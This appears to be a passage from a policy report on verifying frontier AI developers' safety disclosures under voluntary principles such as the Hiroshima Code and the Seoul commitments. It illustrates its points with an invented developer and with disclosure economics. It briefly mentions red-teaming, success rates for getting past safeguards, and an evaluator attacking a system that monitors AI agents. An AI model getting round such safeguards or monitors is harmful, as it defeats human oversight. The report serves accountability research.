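# Verifying AI Developers' Safety Disclosures Against Voluntary International Principles

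## What AI developers promise and what they publish

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also write most of the public record on how safe those systems are. When they release a model, they usually publish documents on what it can do, which dangers they tested for and what protections they added. Much of this reporting follows voluntary international principles, in which governments, sometimes jointly with companies, set out how developers should build AI but attach no legal penalty. The two most important are the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the Seoul commitments. The Hiroshima Code is a list of 11 actions that the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, endorsed in October 2023. The Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are promises about severe risks, first made by 16 companies in May 2024. Both texts call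 for public reporting, but neither created an inspector with the power to open a company's records, so readers often have only the developer's word that the documents are accurate.

### How governments came to rely on voluntary principles

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, adopted its AI Principles, which it calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Two of their five values are transparency and accountability. The Principles now have 47 adherents, including the European Union. In May 2024 the OECD revised them to address generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), which chatbots had made familiar to the public since the Principles were adopted (OECD, 2024).

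By then governments had already started on something more specific. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in May 2023 in response to the rapid spread of generative models, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). That July seven American companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House, among other things, to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies followed in September. On 30 October the G7 (2023) welcomed the Hiroshima Code, called on developers to commit to it and promised to update it as the technology changed.

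Officials said they sought voluntary pledges before laws because companies could act on them immediately. The White House, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the pledges a "bridge to government action" while the administration drafted an executive order and sought legislation. Scientific uncertainty was another reason. The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. Pledges can also cover companies in several countries more easily than a statute can. The 16 companies at Seoul included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit,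 in France in early 2025.

Few people involved thought promises would be enough. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would obviously need other regulatory measures alongside them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, describing early norms on access and disclosure as "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later demand. But if unchecked reporting becomes the norm, it could carry over into law as easily as checked reporting would.

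The Hiroshima Code at first had no mechanism for monitoring who followed it. In March 2024 the G7 undertook to develop one with the OECD's help, and in February 2025 the OECD launched the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire on the Code's 11 actions. Organisations filed 25 reports that year. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, with separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them, and announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). They range from OpenAI and Microsoft to the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, so the number of participants is a poor guide to how many of the most advanced developers take part. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 reports arrived between June and September 2026.

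### The documents a frontier developer publishes

A frontier developer is a company whose general-purpose models are at or near the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues include models up to a year behind the best. Such a company may now publish four types of document, each with a different purpose.

The earliest document is the safety framework, a policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do if they appear. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first version of its framework that September. The central rule is that if a model reaches a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons.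 The matching protections include automatic filters on what the model receives and produces, controls on who may bypass those filters, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had a frontier AI safety framework in December 2025. Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories were among them. The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. All twelve frameworks covered protections for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

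Frameworks also change. Anthropic's went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Version 3.0 separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. The accompanying roadmap contains public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anyone checking the company's conduct therefore has to establish which version applied at the time and which of its statements were commitments.

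A developer publishes a system card (or model card) with a particular model. The card describes the model's abilities, its limits and the results of its safety tests, whereas a framework sets out what the developer intends to do. It often includes findings from outside testers as well as the company's own, and for many readers it is the main source on a new model.

Risk reports are newer, and Anthropic published its first under the revised policy in February 2026. It distinguishes them from system cards, which appear with each release and analyse some dimensions of risk. A risk report is meant to bring together what the models can do, how someone could misuse them, how they could go wrong by themselves, how well the protections work, and how much danger remains. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the interval between reports as three to six months. Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions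 and aims to have outsiders review them.

The fourth kind of disclosure is a company's answers to a questionnaire, chiefly the Hiroshima one, about the organisation itself. The first version of the Hiroshima questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes, from how a company identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content. Bogen and colleagues call this a bird's-eye view that links separate technical documents to how the company makes decisions. Because every company answers the same questions, a customer or researcher can in principle compare companies, which is difficult with system cards that each developer designs for itself.

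Companies publish only part of what they write down. Bogen and colleagues stress that internal records help staff find and reduce risks, while public reports on the same work usually contain less detail. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public but should still share more with trusted parties, such as their home governments.

### Four questions about a disclosure

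A long safety document can easily give the impression that someone has checked its claims, even if no one has. Readers can avoid this mistake by asking four questions: did the company publish anything, is the disclosure complete, is it true, and is the practice it describes good enough?

Norvane, an invented developer, promises in its safety framework that before every release it will test whether its model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that outside experts will examine the final model. Its newest system card reports that its safeguards blocked 97% of dangerous requests about biology, and that outside experts examined the final model.

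Norvane has plainly published something, and anyone with a browser can confirm it.

The disclosure is incomplete because the card contains no results on cyberattacks. A patient reader can find this gap without special access by comparing the card with the framework. Outsiders could not detect some other omissions, for example if Norvane had run the biology test four times and published only the best result.

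The 97% figure matches the company's test logs, but the statement about the final model is false because Norvane kept training the model for three weeks after the experts had finished with it. Someone would need the dated records or a candid employee to discover this.

Confirming that the 97% figure is accurate does not establish whether the practice is good enough. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of getting through, a user who tries 23 times has about a 50% chance (1 − 0.97²³) of succeeding at least once. How bad that is depends on what the model could supply once the safeguard failed, whether Norvane suspends accounts after repeated refusals, and how much risk the public ought to bear.

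A developer may have excellent safeguards and publish nothing about them, or have poor ones and describe them fully and honestly.

When people misread real companies' disclosures, they usually mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. An organisation that completes the Hiroshima questionnaire appears on a public OECD page, but the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* makes clear that a listing is not a certification and that staff check only whether every question has an answer, not the substance of the answers. METR's count of thresholds and halting conditions likewise covers only what the frameworks contain, so a company could score perfectly on it while ignoring its own rules.

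A small case from October 2024 shows that a disclosure can be true without showing that a safety practice is adequate. Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that its latest evaluations had run three days past the three-month interval in its policy, and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The timing breach was easy to identify because the policy specified a number, but the company did the checking itself. It then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Its admission, however candid, doesn't establish whether six months is short enough.

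### Who can answer them

A disclosure is information about a developer's models or practices that the developer publishes or gives to a defined outsider, such as a government institute. An attestation is the developer's formal statement that what it reports is true. Organisations that answer the Hiroshima questionnaire attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. An attestation puts the organisation's name behind its claims but adds no evidence for them.

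A third-party assessment is any outside evaluation of a developer or a model, from a university team reading system cards to a specialist testing an unreleased model. An audit is a narrower kind of assessment, in which an independent party uses non-public information to examine the developer's claims against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. Judging adequacy requires evaluation and a standard to judge against. An audit in their sense includes both verification and evaluation.

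They also explain why neither the company nor outsiders can do the job alone. The company has the access but also a conflict of interest, because it wants to release its product. Outsiders may have no such conflict, but they often see too little to assess the risk, and most third-party assessments today rely on public information and public products. The argument is persuasive, though some of the authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that already assess frontier developers and could gain from a market in audits.

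Government institutes have some of the closest outside contact with developers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found problems which developers then fixed. Non-profit evaluators do similar work by agreement with the companies. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to their models. In one project, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that no one could have found by reading public documents. But such work depends on the company's willingness to give the evaluator access.

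Academic scorers don't need companies' permission, because they read what companies publish and mark it against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company reports tests by outside experts. The OECD collects and publishes the Hiroshima reports without judging them. Regulators have recently become involved too, and they can compel companies to act. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework much like the one that companies voluntarily promised in Seoul.

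These actors produce different kinds of evidence, and each kind reaches some of the four questions better than others.

| Kind of evidence | What it can answer | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | Whether the company published, and what it claims | Nobody else has confirmed the claims |
| Scores compiled from public documents | Whether the public record is complete, measured against a fixed list | A false statement can score as well as a true one |
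| Independent reviews with non-public access | Whether particular claims are true and, given a standard, whether the practice is good enough | The reviewer may see only what the company chooses to show |
| Technical proofs | Whether one precise claim is true, such as how much computing power a training run used | A proven fact may still describe a poor practice |
| Documented failures | Whether a given disclosure was late, incomplete or false | Known cases do not give the rate of failure |
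| Experience in other industries | Whether reporting and auditing changed conduct there | AI changes faster than most audited products |
| Legal duties and supervision | Whether a company must publish, and what a false statement can cost it | A duty has little force if no authority checks compliance |

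## What the international principles ask developers to disclose

An outsider can hold a developer to a promise about disclosure only if it specifies what the developer will reveal, to whom and when. The OECD AI Principles, the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments all contain promises about disclosure. In February 2026 a group of companies added the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are mostly about how people use AI and how well it works in different languages.

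### Who has promised what

None of the four is legally binding, but they differ in who could be accused of breaking them. The Principles are part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to follow. The Recommendation is also addressed to all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, but companies do not sign it, so there is no list of companies that have accepted the Principles.

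The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers, which may include universities and public bodies, to follow its 11 actions. Almost every sentence describes what organisations "should" do. A few passages state that organisations "commit" to something, but a company makes that commitment only if it chooses to endorse the Code.

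The Seoul commitments are firmer. Their main verbs are "undertake" and "will". Sixteen named companies initially agreed to them, and the UK government had added more to the list by February 2025. However, the text that AGORA reproduces applies only to frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory whose best model has fallen behind could argue that it no longer has anything to report, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it is right.

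India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February 2026. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) at the think tank Carnegie India, counts thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. The companies promised to publish aggregated findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

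| | OECD AI Principles | Hiroshima Code | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Anyone who builds, deploys or operates an AI system | Organisations developing the most advanced systems | Signatory companies, for frontier models only | Signatory companies |
| What | Capabilities and limitations; where feasible, the data and logic behind an output | A report on each significant new release; incidents; governance and risk policies | A safety framework, how the company carries it out, and what part outsiders play | Statistics on real-world use |
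| To whom | Users, people affected and other stakeholders | The public; for incidents, also other developers, authorities, civil society and academics | The public; further detail to "trusted actors" | The public, with policymakers and researchers chiefly in mind |
| By when | No date | No fixed dates; reports accompany significant releases | Framework by the Paris summit of February 2025; no date for the rest | The next summit, in Geneva in 2027 |
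| What companies may withhold | Whatever the context makes inappropriate | Intellectual property, when sharing information on incidents; other limits depend on "as appropriate" | Details that would increase risk, and commercial secrets whose release would do disproportionate harm | Data on individual users |
| Who checks | Nobody checks companies; an OECD committee reviews the Recommendation | Governments promised monitoring tools | Nobody; companies explain any outside involvement | Nobody; companies report their own progress |

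### What the public should be able to read

The OECD's transparency principle (1.3) is mainly for people who encounter AI in daily life. AI actors should provide "meaningful information" so that people understand what a system can and cannot do, know when they are dealing with one, and can challenge an output that harms them. Where feasible and useful, they should also explain in plain language which data and reasoning led to the output. This would help someone refused a loan by a bank's system much more than someone who wants to know whether a chatbot could assist in making a biological weapon, because the person at risk from the weapon is not the user and has no decision to contest. The 2024 revision clarified what information AI actors should provide, but the level of detail still depends on the context and the state of the art. In practice, the organisation making the disclosure judges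 both.

The Hiroshima Code is more specific. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases" and keep it up to date. The report should cover the tests they ran for safety, security, societal and human rights risks, the model's abilities and significant limitations, and its effects on matters such as privacy and discrimination. It should also give the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, insofar as those results bear on whether the model was fit to leave development. These results could be very useful because readers could compare them with the decision to release the model. But the list is introduced with "for example", so a developer who leaves them out could argue that they were optional.

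Action 1 describes the testing that these reports should draw on. Developers should use both their own testers and independent outsiders, and test at several points, particularly before release. The Code lists seven areas of risk for them to consider, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Developers should also document the work and keep records that let someone trace the data, processes and decisions behind a system. Action 1 does not require them to publish those records, and action 3 does not specify whose red-teaming results the reports should include or who should write them up. A developer can therefore commission an outside test, summarise the findings itself and keep the testers' report private.

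Under Action 5, developers should "develop, implement and disclose" policies for governing AI and managing its risks, update those policies regularly and train staff to follow them. A company that published a policy and then ignored it would have failed to "implement" it. But the company has to disclose only the policy itself, so readers would have no evidence of whether anyone followed it.

The Seoul commitments go further on this point. Signatories first promised to publish a safety framework. Clause VII then requires "public transparency on the implementation" of the preceding six clauses. Under those clauses, companies assess risks before release, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risk below those thresholds, and, in the extreme, refrain from developing or deploying a model that they cannot make safe enough. A company that publishes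 a framework but never reports how it applied the framework has kept its first promise but not clause VII. This difference is easy to miss because a framework is a single document that anyone can look for, while evidence of implementation has no set form and companies must keep providing it.

A definition at the end of the Seoul text adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This may be the closest any of the four texts comes to requiring checkable claims. Companies may define a threshold by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. But the definition does not specify who should be able to make the assessment. A company has arguably met the requirement even if only its own staff can tell that a model has breached a threshold, which leaves the public no better off.

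The New Delhi pledge on usage data covers a more modest subject but has a deadline. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) describes a pledge to publish statistical findings from anonymised and aggregated usage data, either directly or through international collaborations. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) gives the next summit as the deadline. Companies remain free to choose their tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Two companies could therefore both comply and publish figures that cannot be compared.

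The promise on usage statistics is meant to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. The statistics could also reveal something about safety, such as how often people seek help with cyberattacks, but a company could keep the promise without including such figures. The promise on languages also has some bearing on safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Yoruba. As Kumar describes it, however, companies will work together on evaluations and benchmarks, which they could do without publishing the results.

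Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to coordinate action on AI risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk advocacy group, told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these had made it into the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. But New Delhi added almost nothing to what companies had already promised in Seoul that would help anyone verify safety disclosures.

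### Records and incidents

Under the OECD's accountability principle (1.5), AI actors should ensure traceability, which means keeping enough of a record of datasets, processes and decisions that someone can later analyse a system's outputs and answer questions about them. The 2024 revision expanded the passages on traceability and risk management and moved them into this principle. Almost any later check depends on good records, which can help an investigator even if the public never sees them. The principle mentions "responses to inquiry" but doesn't give anyone the right to inquire.

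The OECD's choice of the word "accountability" helps to explain why. The commentary to the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* uses "liability" for adverse legal consequences and "accountability" for an ethical or other expectation that organisations can explain their decisions and will act to do better after a bad outcome. Organisations can demonstrate accountability by documenting key decisions or by "conducting or allowing auditing where justified". The principle does not mention audits, and the commentary leaves open who decides when one is justified.

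Action 4 of the Hiroshima Code, which covers incidents, says developers should "work towards" sharing information with one another and with governments, civil society and academics. This information includes evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or unintended), and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also establish or join mechanisms for shared standards and best practices. The Code does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, and it asks developers to share information with public authorities only where "appropriate". It also asks that reporting protect intellectual property. Action 3, on public reports, has no such clause, so the Code protects secrets less explicitly in public reports than in information shared with a smaller group.

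### What the Seoul signatories may keep back

The Seoul text has the most carefully drafted exceptions of the four. Clause VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it might "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate" to the benefit to society.

Both grounds have legitimate uses. If a company published the exact wording that defeats its biological safeguards, it would be giving people instructions for misuse. A detailed account of how it trained a model might mainly help its competitors.

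The sentence is ambiguous, however. If "to a degree disproportionate" applies only to commercial information, then even a slight increase in risk justifies withholding information. If it applies to both grounds, a company must also weigh a small security risk against the value of informing the public, and should sometimes publish anyway. The second reading seems better to me as policy.

Under the principles, a company should publish even commercially sensitive details when the public benefit is large enough, so commercial secrets have no blanket exemption. But the company decides whether the benefit outweighs the commercial cost, and it bears that cost while other people receive most of the benefit.

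The clause also doesn't require a company to reveal that it has withheld something. If a signatory publishes no results on cyberattacks, a reader cannot tell whether it skipped the tests or ran them and judged the results too dangerous to release. In most cases, stating that results exist and on which ground the company withheld them would reveal very little.

Information that is too sensitive for the public should still go to "trusted actors", including the company's home government or a body that the government appoints. The wording here is weaker, with "should" instead of "will" and the qualifier "as appropriate". The text does not define a trusted actor, set a date for sharing, or require anyone to tell the public that sharing took place.

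It does define a home government, as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Nine of the sixteen original signatories have their headquarters in the United States, and the other seven are spread across five countries, so no single government would receive the confidential detail from all sixteen through this route. Britain, which co-hosted the summit and runs one of the leading testing institutes, is not the home government of any signatory. Its institute can qualify as a trusted actor only if a company chooses to treat it as one.

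### Who is supposed to check

The second of the Seoul text's three outcomes is that companies are "accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. Under its only clause, clause VI, companies are to adhere to their earlier promises, keep their internal governance under review, and assign roles and sufficient resources. All of this happens inside the company, so although a safety team with a budget and authority may prevent a great deal of harm, outsiders learn about its work only through disclosures made under the transparency clauses.

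Under clause VIII, companies must explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of the models, the adequacy of the safety framework, and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company can comply by stating that no outsider takes part. That answer would be embarrassing but valuable, because readers would know that they have only the company's word. What a company discloses about adherence is the most revealing, since it may invite many experts to test its models and comment on its framework while letting nobody examine whether it followed its own rules. Clause VIII also lacks clause VII's exceptions for risk and commercial secrets, and naming the kind of outsider involved seems unlikely to endanger anyone.

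In the Hiroshima Code, the G7 governments promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools that would "help organizations stay accountable", and they encouraged companies to assess themselves in the meantime. This later led to the OECD's reporting questionnaire. According to The Asia Group, companies are expected to use channels such as this questionnaire to report progress on the New Delhi commitments as well. This makes the reports public, but no one is assigned to examine them.

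An OECD committee must report on the implementation, dissemination and continued relevance of the OECD Recommendation within five years of its 2024 revision, and at least every ten years after that. Frontier developers may release dozens of models between reports.

### Two promises put to the test

Suppose that Norvane, the invented developer from the previous section, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published its safety framework on 3 March 2025. Anyone can establish from public dates that Norvane missed the deadline, which was the Paris summit that ended on 11 February. Someone might still dispute whether the document counts as a safety framework. The Seoul text helps settle this because it lists what companies should set out, including thresholds and the steps to take when a model reaches them, so a two-page statement of Norvane's values would not qualify.

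Suppose Norvane has also endorsed the Hiroshima Code. In June, a user finds a way around its biological safeguards. Norvane fixes the fault six weeks later and tells nobody outside the company. Action 4 of the Code covers attempts to circumvent safeguards, so it applies here. But Norvane could argue that it hasn't broken its promise, because it is working towards sharing such information, it is in talks about joining a suitable mechanism, and disclosure was not appropriate in this case. Even someone with every email Norvane sent that summer could not prove this wrong, because the Code doesn't specify what Norvane had to do by the end of the summer.

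If Norvane had instead promised to notify its home government within 30 days whenever someone defeated a safeguard against biological weapons, the promise would be specific enough to break. An investigator with the company's dated records could determine whether it had kept the promise, though the public still couldn't.

### Why governments accept loose wording

Officials and companies left so much open partly to encourage participation. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) notes that some observers criticised the commitments for being voluntary, but considers it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies joined, given how differently their countries regulate technology. A text that obliged companies to give test results to foreign governments would probably have lost some of them. The Hiroshima Code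 similarly allows each jurisdiction to implement the actions in its own way. In New Delhi, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, which leaves little room for anything stricter than a voluntary text if American support is essential.

The declarations that governments adopted at the four summits offer a rough test of this argument. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi, where 92 countries endorsed the text, far more than before. The New Delhi result is consistent with weaker language winning wider support, but the earlier summits fit that pattern less well. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which mentioned safety most often. Britain and the United States both declined to sign in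 Paris, Britain partly because it thought the statement did not go far enough on national security, which suggests that vaguer wording can also lose signatories. Counting one term is a crude measure, however, and companies may respond differently from governments.

The better argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows the best way to test these models. If the G7 had written a particular test into the Code in 2023, developers might still be reporting results on it long after all new models were passing it. This is why both the Code and the Seoul text leave room for revision.

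Loose wording in the principles lets a company that discloses almost nothing claim the same compliance as one that discloses a great deal. The candid company exposes its weaknesses to critics and competitors, while its rival still gets credit for signing. Over time, that gives the candid company a reason to publish less.

The texts are also vaguer than uncertainty about testing methods justifies. A company can be free to choose its tests and still state which version of the model it tested, when, who did the testing and whether it has withheld any results. Those facts will remain relevant as tests improve. As many companies might not have signed a text that required them, but sixteen, including some from the United States and China, accepted the Seoul deadline, which is some evidence that precision need not drive companies away. Because the Seoul commitment named a document and a date, METR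 could later list the signatories that still had no framework, but nobody could make a similar list of companies that failed to share enough with trusted actors.

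## What makes a disclosure verifiable

A developer that writes "we red-team our models before release" has given readers almost nothing to check, because the sentence would be true whether forty specialists attacked the model for two months or one employee spent an afternoon on it. A verifiable disclosure needs seven things: a claim specific enough to be false, a stated criterion, evidence, access for the person checking, that person's independence from the developer, an expiry date for the finding, and a consequence if the claim is false. Better wording can supply the claim, the criterion and the date. The other four require the developer to spend money, reveal confidential information or give up some control.

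### Rewriting one sentence

Norvane, the invented developer, releases a model called N4 on 10 June and publishes that sentence about it. To improve the sentence, Norvane first has to make a claim that could turn out to be wrong. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, faced the same problem when they scored 16 companies on the White House pledges. The pledges gave no way to decide whether a company had kept them, so the researchers broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three of these cover red-teaming: whether the company uses its own testers, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the testing covers the risks listed in the pledge.

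Norvane could truthfully answer yes to all three after a very limited exercise, so it also needs to give dates and quantities. It writes that twelve testers, eight of them from outside the company, spent 900 hours between 4 and 29 May trying to get help with biological weapons from N4. Even the name "N4" is ambiguous because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the same model can behave quite differently once a company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Norvane therefore has to specify that the testers attacked the configuration it released.

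The claim now describes Norvane's effort but not whether it succeeded. To judge success, Norvane needs a criterion, which it should choose before testing starts. It decides not to release N4 if two outside biologists judge that the testers got usable answers to more than two of 50 questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering criteria in advance, a common practice in the sciences, because a company that sees its results first can usually find a standard those results meet. They concede that nobody has yet produced generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. Norvane can therefore pick an easy test, but experts can at least see that it is easy and object.

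The evidence consists of the testers' transcripts, the biologists' grading sheets, the timesheets and a record linking the tested configuration to the released one. It has to be complete enough for a second examiner to repeat the work and reach the same result.

Norvane can't publish the transcripts because they could give the public usable answers about biological weapons, so someone else must have access to them in private. Brundage and colleagues borrow some methods from company mergers, in which a buyer's representatives examine a rival's secrets in a "clean room" and stay out of any decision where that knowledge would give them an advantage. An auditor could similarly read the transcripts at Norvane's offices or on a monitored laptop. The auditor must also keep the questions it uses to re-test N4 secret from Norvane, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them. Cryptographic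 methods may eventually let an auditor confirm some facts without seeing the underlying material.

The eight outside testers do not count as independent checkers, because Norvane chose them, paid them and wrote up their results. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee should not depend on the findings, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of being hired again. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees commonly counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers, and charged each the same fee, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% and eleven to keep each below 10%. Only twelve companies had a frontier safety framework in December 2025, so specialist auditors will find these limits hard to meet unless they take on other work or someone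 other than the developers pays them.

In August, Norvane adds web browsing to N4. The May results remain true of the May configuration, but customers are now using a different one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes materially. Nobody has agreed on how large a change is material. Norvane could avoid the problem by also setting a fixed expiry date.

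Finally, somebody at Norvane has to lose something if the statement is false. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models people who lose something by misreporting, and finds that as the loss becomes small, their statements come arbitrarily close to those of people who can lie without penalty. The penalty needed to deter lying depends on the chance of getting caught. If a false claim lets Norvane launch early and earn an extra $50 million, and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million for lying to lose money on average. If better access raises the chance of detection to 50%, a penalty of just over $100 million is enough.

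Norvane's statement might now read:

> Between 4 and 29 May, twelve testers, eight of them from outside Norvane, spent 900 hours trying to get help with biological weapons from N4 in the configuration we released on 10 June. We ran no other biological red-teaming on this model. Before the testing began, we decided not to release N4 if the testers got a usable answer to more than two of 50 questions, and they got one. An auditor with no other business with us has read every transcript and repeated ten of the questions. This finding expires on 10 December, or earlier if we change the model, its filters or its tools. If any of it is false, we will withdraw N4 and refund customers for the period.

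The revised disclosure is much longer than the original, but it fits in a paragraph and would not help anyone build a weapon. It could also be entirely true and still describe a poor practice, for example if the 50 questions missed the steps that people find hardest.

### What readers should make of silence

Norvane might prefer to publish nothing. In 1981, economists studied whether sellers who know more than their customers can get away with saying nothing.

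*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and the law forbids lying. If the label promises "at least six", a sensible customer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the box has no label, the customer concludes that it is empty.

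The same reasoning applies to safety. In a simple example, many AI companies have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own quality but customers do not, so they value every company that discloses nothing at the average quality of all such companies.

Suppose first that disclosure is free and anyone can check it. If all the companies are silent, customers value each at 50. Companies above 50 then gain by disclosing, and once they do, the average of the silent group falls to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 then disclose too, lowering the average to 12.5. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to disclose. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, and called the customer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Grossman found it remarkable that even a monopolist, with no better rival to expose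 it, would disclose fully.

Now let disclosure cost 10. A company of quality *t* ends up with *t* − 10 if it discloses. If it stays silent along with every company below it, customers value it at *t*/2. The company that is indifferent between the two has

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

Companies below 20 stay silent. A company at 15 gets 10 by staying silent but would get only 5 by disclosing, while a company at 30 discloses and keeps 20. The threshold is always twice the cost of disclosure, so at a cost of 20 every company below 40 stays silent, and at a cost of 50 every company does. The cost includes fees and staff time, but for a company that spends billions on computing, the larger part is probably what competitors could learn from the disclosure.

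Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that when disclosure is costly, free markets produce too much of it, and found no support for making it compulsory. For example, if companies spend money to stand out from the rest but customers would have bought from all of them anyway, the spending only changes who gets the higher price. The argument applies poorly to frontier AI because many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not its customers, and its price does not reflect their losses. Jovanovic also warned that the results seemed to depend on assuming that nobody can misrepresent anything.

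Full disclosure also depends on other assumptions that often don't hold for AI companies. One is that customers can tell when a seller is holding something back. Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Under the Seoul commitments they often can't, because a company may withhold dangerous results without revealing that it has, so a silent company may have a good reason. If one company in ten has a genuine security reason for staying silent, and outsiders cannot tell which, then even when disclosure is free, every company scoring below about 24 gains by staying silent too. The silent group would contain the 10% with good reasons, whose average is 50, and about 22% with something to hide, whose average is 12, for a combined average of 24. If half of all companies have good reasons, the threshold rises to 41. Requiring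 companies to say when they have withheld results would remove much of this advantage if an outsider could confirm what they say.

Companies can also choose which results to report. In a second version of Milgrom's model, customers can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman shows them the most favourable ones. Customers who know how many pieces there were can allow for this. If Norvane's test scores were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, a single run would average 50, but the best of four would average 80. Readers who did not know about the other three runs would overrate Norvane by 30 points on average. This is why Norvane says in its improved statement that it ran no other biological red-teaming.

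Buyers may also disagree about what quality is. *Private disclosure* (de Meza, 1984) showed that a truthful seller may reveal too little if customers rank products differently. A hospital may care most about errors, while a biosecurity official worries about weapons. If Norvane publishes nothing on a subject, the two have no common worst case to assume.

### When nobody can check

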